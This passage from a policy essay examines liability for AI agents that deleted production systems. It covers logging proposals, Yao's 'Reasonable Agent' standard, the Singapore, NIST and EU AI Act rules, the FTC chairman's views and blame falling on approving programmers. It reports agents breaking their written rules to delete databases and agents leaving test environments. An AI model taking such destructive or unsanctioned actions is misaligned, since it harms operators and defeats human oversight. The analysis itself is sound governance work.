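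| Proposal | What it records | Who would probably keep it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which running copy acted, and its properties | Tool vendor or operator, and hosts that check it | Hosts could track an agent across services |
| Identity binding | The person or company behind the agent | Host or trusted intermediary | The operator is no longer fully anonymous |
| Signed delegation | Who gave the agent which permissions | Operator and host | The host learns which employee assigned the work |
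| Tamper-evident log | Requests, commands, approvals and access | Tool vendor or operator, with fingerprints held elsewhere | The log may expose secrets and customers' data |

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao builds logging into a proposed standard of care for developers, which in Yao's usage can include the company that sells the agent product. An agent would meet the "Reasonable Agent" standard if its design enforced four requirements:

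- **Constraint verification gates:** before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets a person's confirmation.
- **Epistemic transparency:** when someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the product shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding:** the product checks during the task that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing permissions or limiting the number of commands.
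- **Forensic logging:** whoever controls the recording keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, commands, approvals, permissions, the state of the system and the grounding checks.

The DataTalks.Club deletion shows why the wording of a confirmation matters. Grigorev saw the command "terraform destroy" and approved it, thinking it would remove duplicates. A prompt that described the effect, such as "this will delete the live course platform", would have given him a much better chance of noticing the mistake. To generate that prompt, the product would first have had to determine what the state file contained.

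Yao argues that courts could apply the standard without much expertise in machine learning, because they would look for identifiable features instead of judging the model's output. But a vendor could meet a simple test for confirmation prompts and still prevent few deletions, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to prompts. A court should therefore consider both whether the product had a safeguard and how well it worked.

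If the party that controlled the logs did not keep adequate ones, Yao would let the court draw an adverse inference, meaning it may assume the missing record would have hurt that party. The court could also shift the burden of proof to that party. If the booking company's vendor had no record of whether its product asked for confirmation, the vendor would then have to prove that it did.

This goes further than the usual American rule. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if a party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. The rule also covers only existing data that the party should have kept for a lawsuit, so a vendor can avoid it by recording very little from the start. Yao would count such poor recording as evidence of a defective design.

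Some operators ask vendors not to store their prompts, to protect trade secrets or personal data. If the vendor offered a secure log and the operator declined it, the adverse inference from the missing log should fall on the operator, not the vendor. Otherwise vendors would have a reason to store everything, whatever operators wanted.

### Which rules are binding

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy, decide which steps need human approval, test the agent and train its users. It also recommends giving agents their own identities, dividing responsibilities clearly between the companies involved and checking that human oversight works. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible for their agents under existing law.

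In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to delegate access and log what agents do. NIST's standards do not normally bind private companies, but they can affect lawsuits because contracts may require companies to follow them and courts may treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

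The EU AI Act is binding, but many of its duties depend on how a company uses an AI system. The provider is the company that markets a system under its own name, here usually the tool vendor. For high-risk systems, providers must build in automatic logging and a means of human oversight. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that deployers, here the operators, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable skills, training and authority. Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months.

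An operator can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

High-risk uses include screening job applicants and acting as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that repairs a booking website would normally do neither, so the Act's logging duties would probably not have applied to any of the four deletions even in Europe. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

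| Framework | Binding? | Model developer | Tool vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Agree on responsibilities with other companies | Agree on responsibilities; test the agent if it also deploys it | Limit access, set approval points and check that oversight works |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Contribute to standards | Contribute to standards | Contribute to standards |
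| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | None, unless it also counts as the model's provider | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None, unless it also provides the system | Build in logging and human oversight | Follow instructions, assign skilled overseers and keep logs |

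The table leaves out the infrastructure host because the AI Act gives no role to a company that only receives an agent's commands. The Act sets duties that regulators enforce and has no rules on who compensates a victim. A breach of those duties may help the shops prove carelessness, but they would still need a claim under another law.

### Ferguson's view of agents as tools

American officials have mostly relied on existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue agents.

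Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports his argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?". Ferguson regards human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports his claim that in cases where AI companies had said a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it following instructions.

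Ferguson is right that calling an agent autonomous should not excuse the people who built it or gave it access. California's AB 316 already bars that defence. But the agent in the PocketOS incident does not fit his description of a tool that obeys. As Brinsa points out, it broke its written rules without exceeding its access. Nobody had told it to delete the database, so the instruction alone would not show whether to blame PocketOS, Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

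Ferguson emphasised audit trails in remarks at a conference, but no rule, statute or court decision yet supports those remarks, as Brinsa notes. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they create a de facto federal standard, under which companies need unalterable logs of who authorised a task and within what limits, but this overstates their effect. Companies still have a practical reason to keep such logs, because the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The investigation covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

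Ferguson's record also suggests he would not blame developers for everything their tools do. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the tool also had lawful uses. The same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A vendor that advertised guardrails its agent lacked would resemble DoNotPay more than Rytr.

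### When the record blames the wrong person

Approval prompts and logs could make the division of blame less fair. At the booking company, the log might record that the programmer clicked "yes" at 14:04, a minute before the deletion. It would probably not record the vendor's decision to display dozens of similar prompts, or how the developer trained the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

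The danger is realistic. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command late in a session, and Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors often shifted the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim. A programmer may also not have time to check properly. If five agents each ask for approval 12 times an hour and each check takes two minutes, reviewing one hour's requests takes two hours.

Reed and colleagues recognise that people may rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, and expect regulated companies to counter this through training and better processes. That rightly makes the employer responsible as well as the person who approved the suggestion. But training isn't enough if reviewers have one hour to do two hours of checks. The employer would have to reduce the number of approval requests, hire more reviewers or restrict what the agents can do.

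Reed and colleagues also cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that a responsible party must know of a risk and be able to control it at the same time. This suggests treating decisions about access differently from approvals of individual prompts. When a company stores a powerful token where an agent can read it, somebody usually has time to check what the token allows. A programmer answering the fiftieth prompt of the day may be able to refuse but not know enough to realize they should.

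Removing the logs would not protect the programmer. If the agent had used the programmer's own token, the host's record would make it look as if the programmer had deleted the database by hand. A detailed log could show that the agent proposed the command and that the prompt did not mention the live database.

A fair log would record the exact text of the approval prompt, how many others the programmer had answered that day, and whether anyone could undo the action. The court should also have the vendor's figures on how often users approve requests, since they show whether the vendor could reasonably rely on the prompt. Recording how long each employee looks at a prompt might provide better evidence, but it would also let employers monitor their staff minute by minute. Courts can often do without that record, because approving the request is weak evidence of carelessness if the prompt concealed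 the danger or the workload made checking impossible, however long the programmer looked at the screen.
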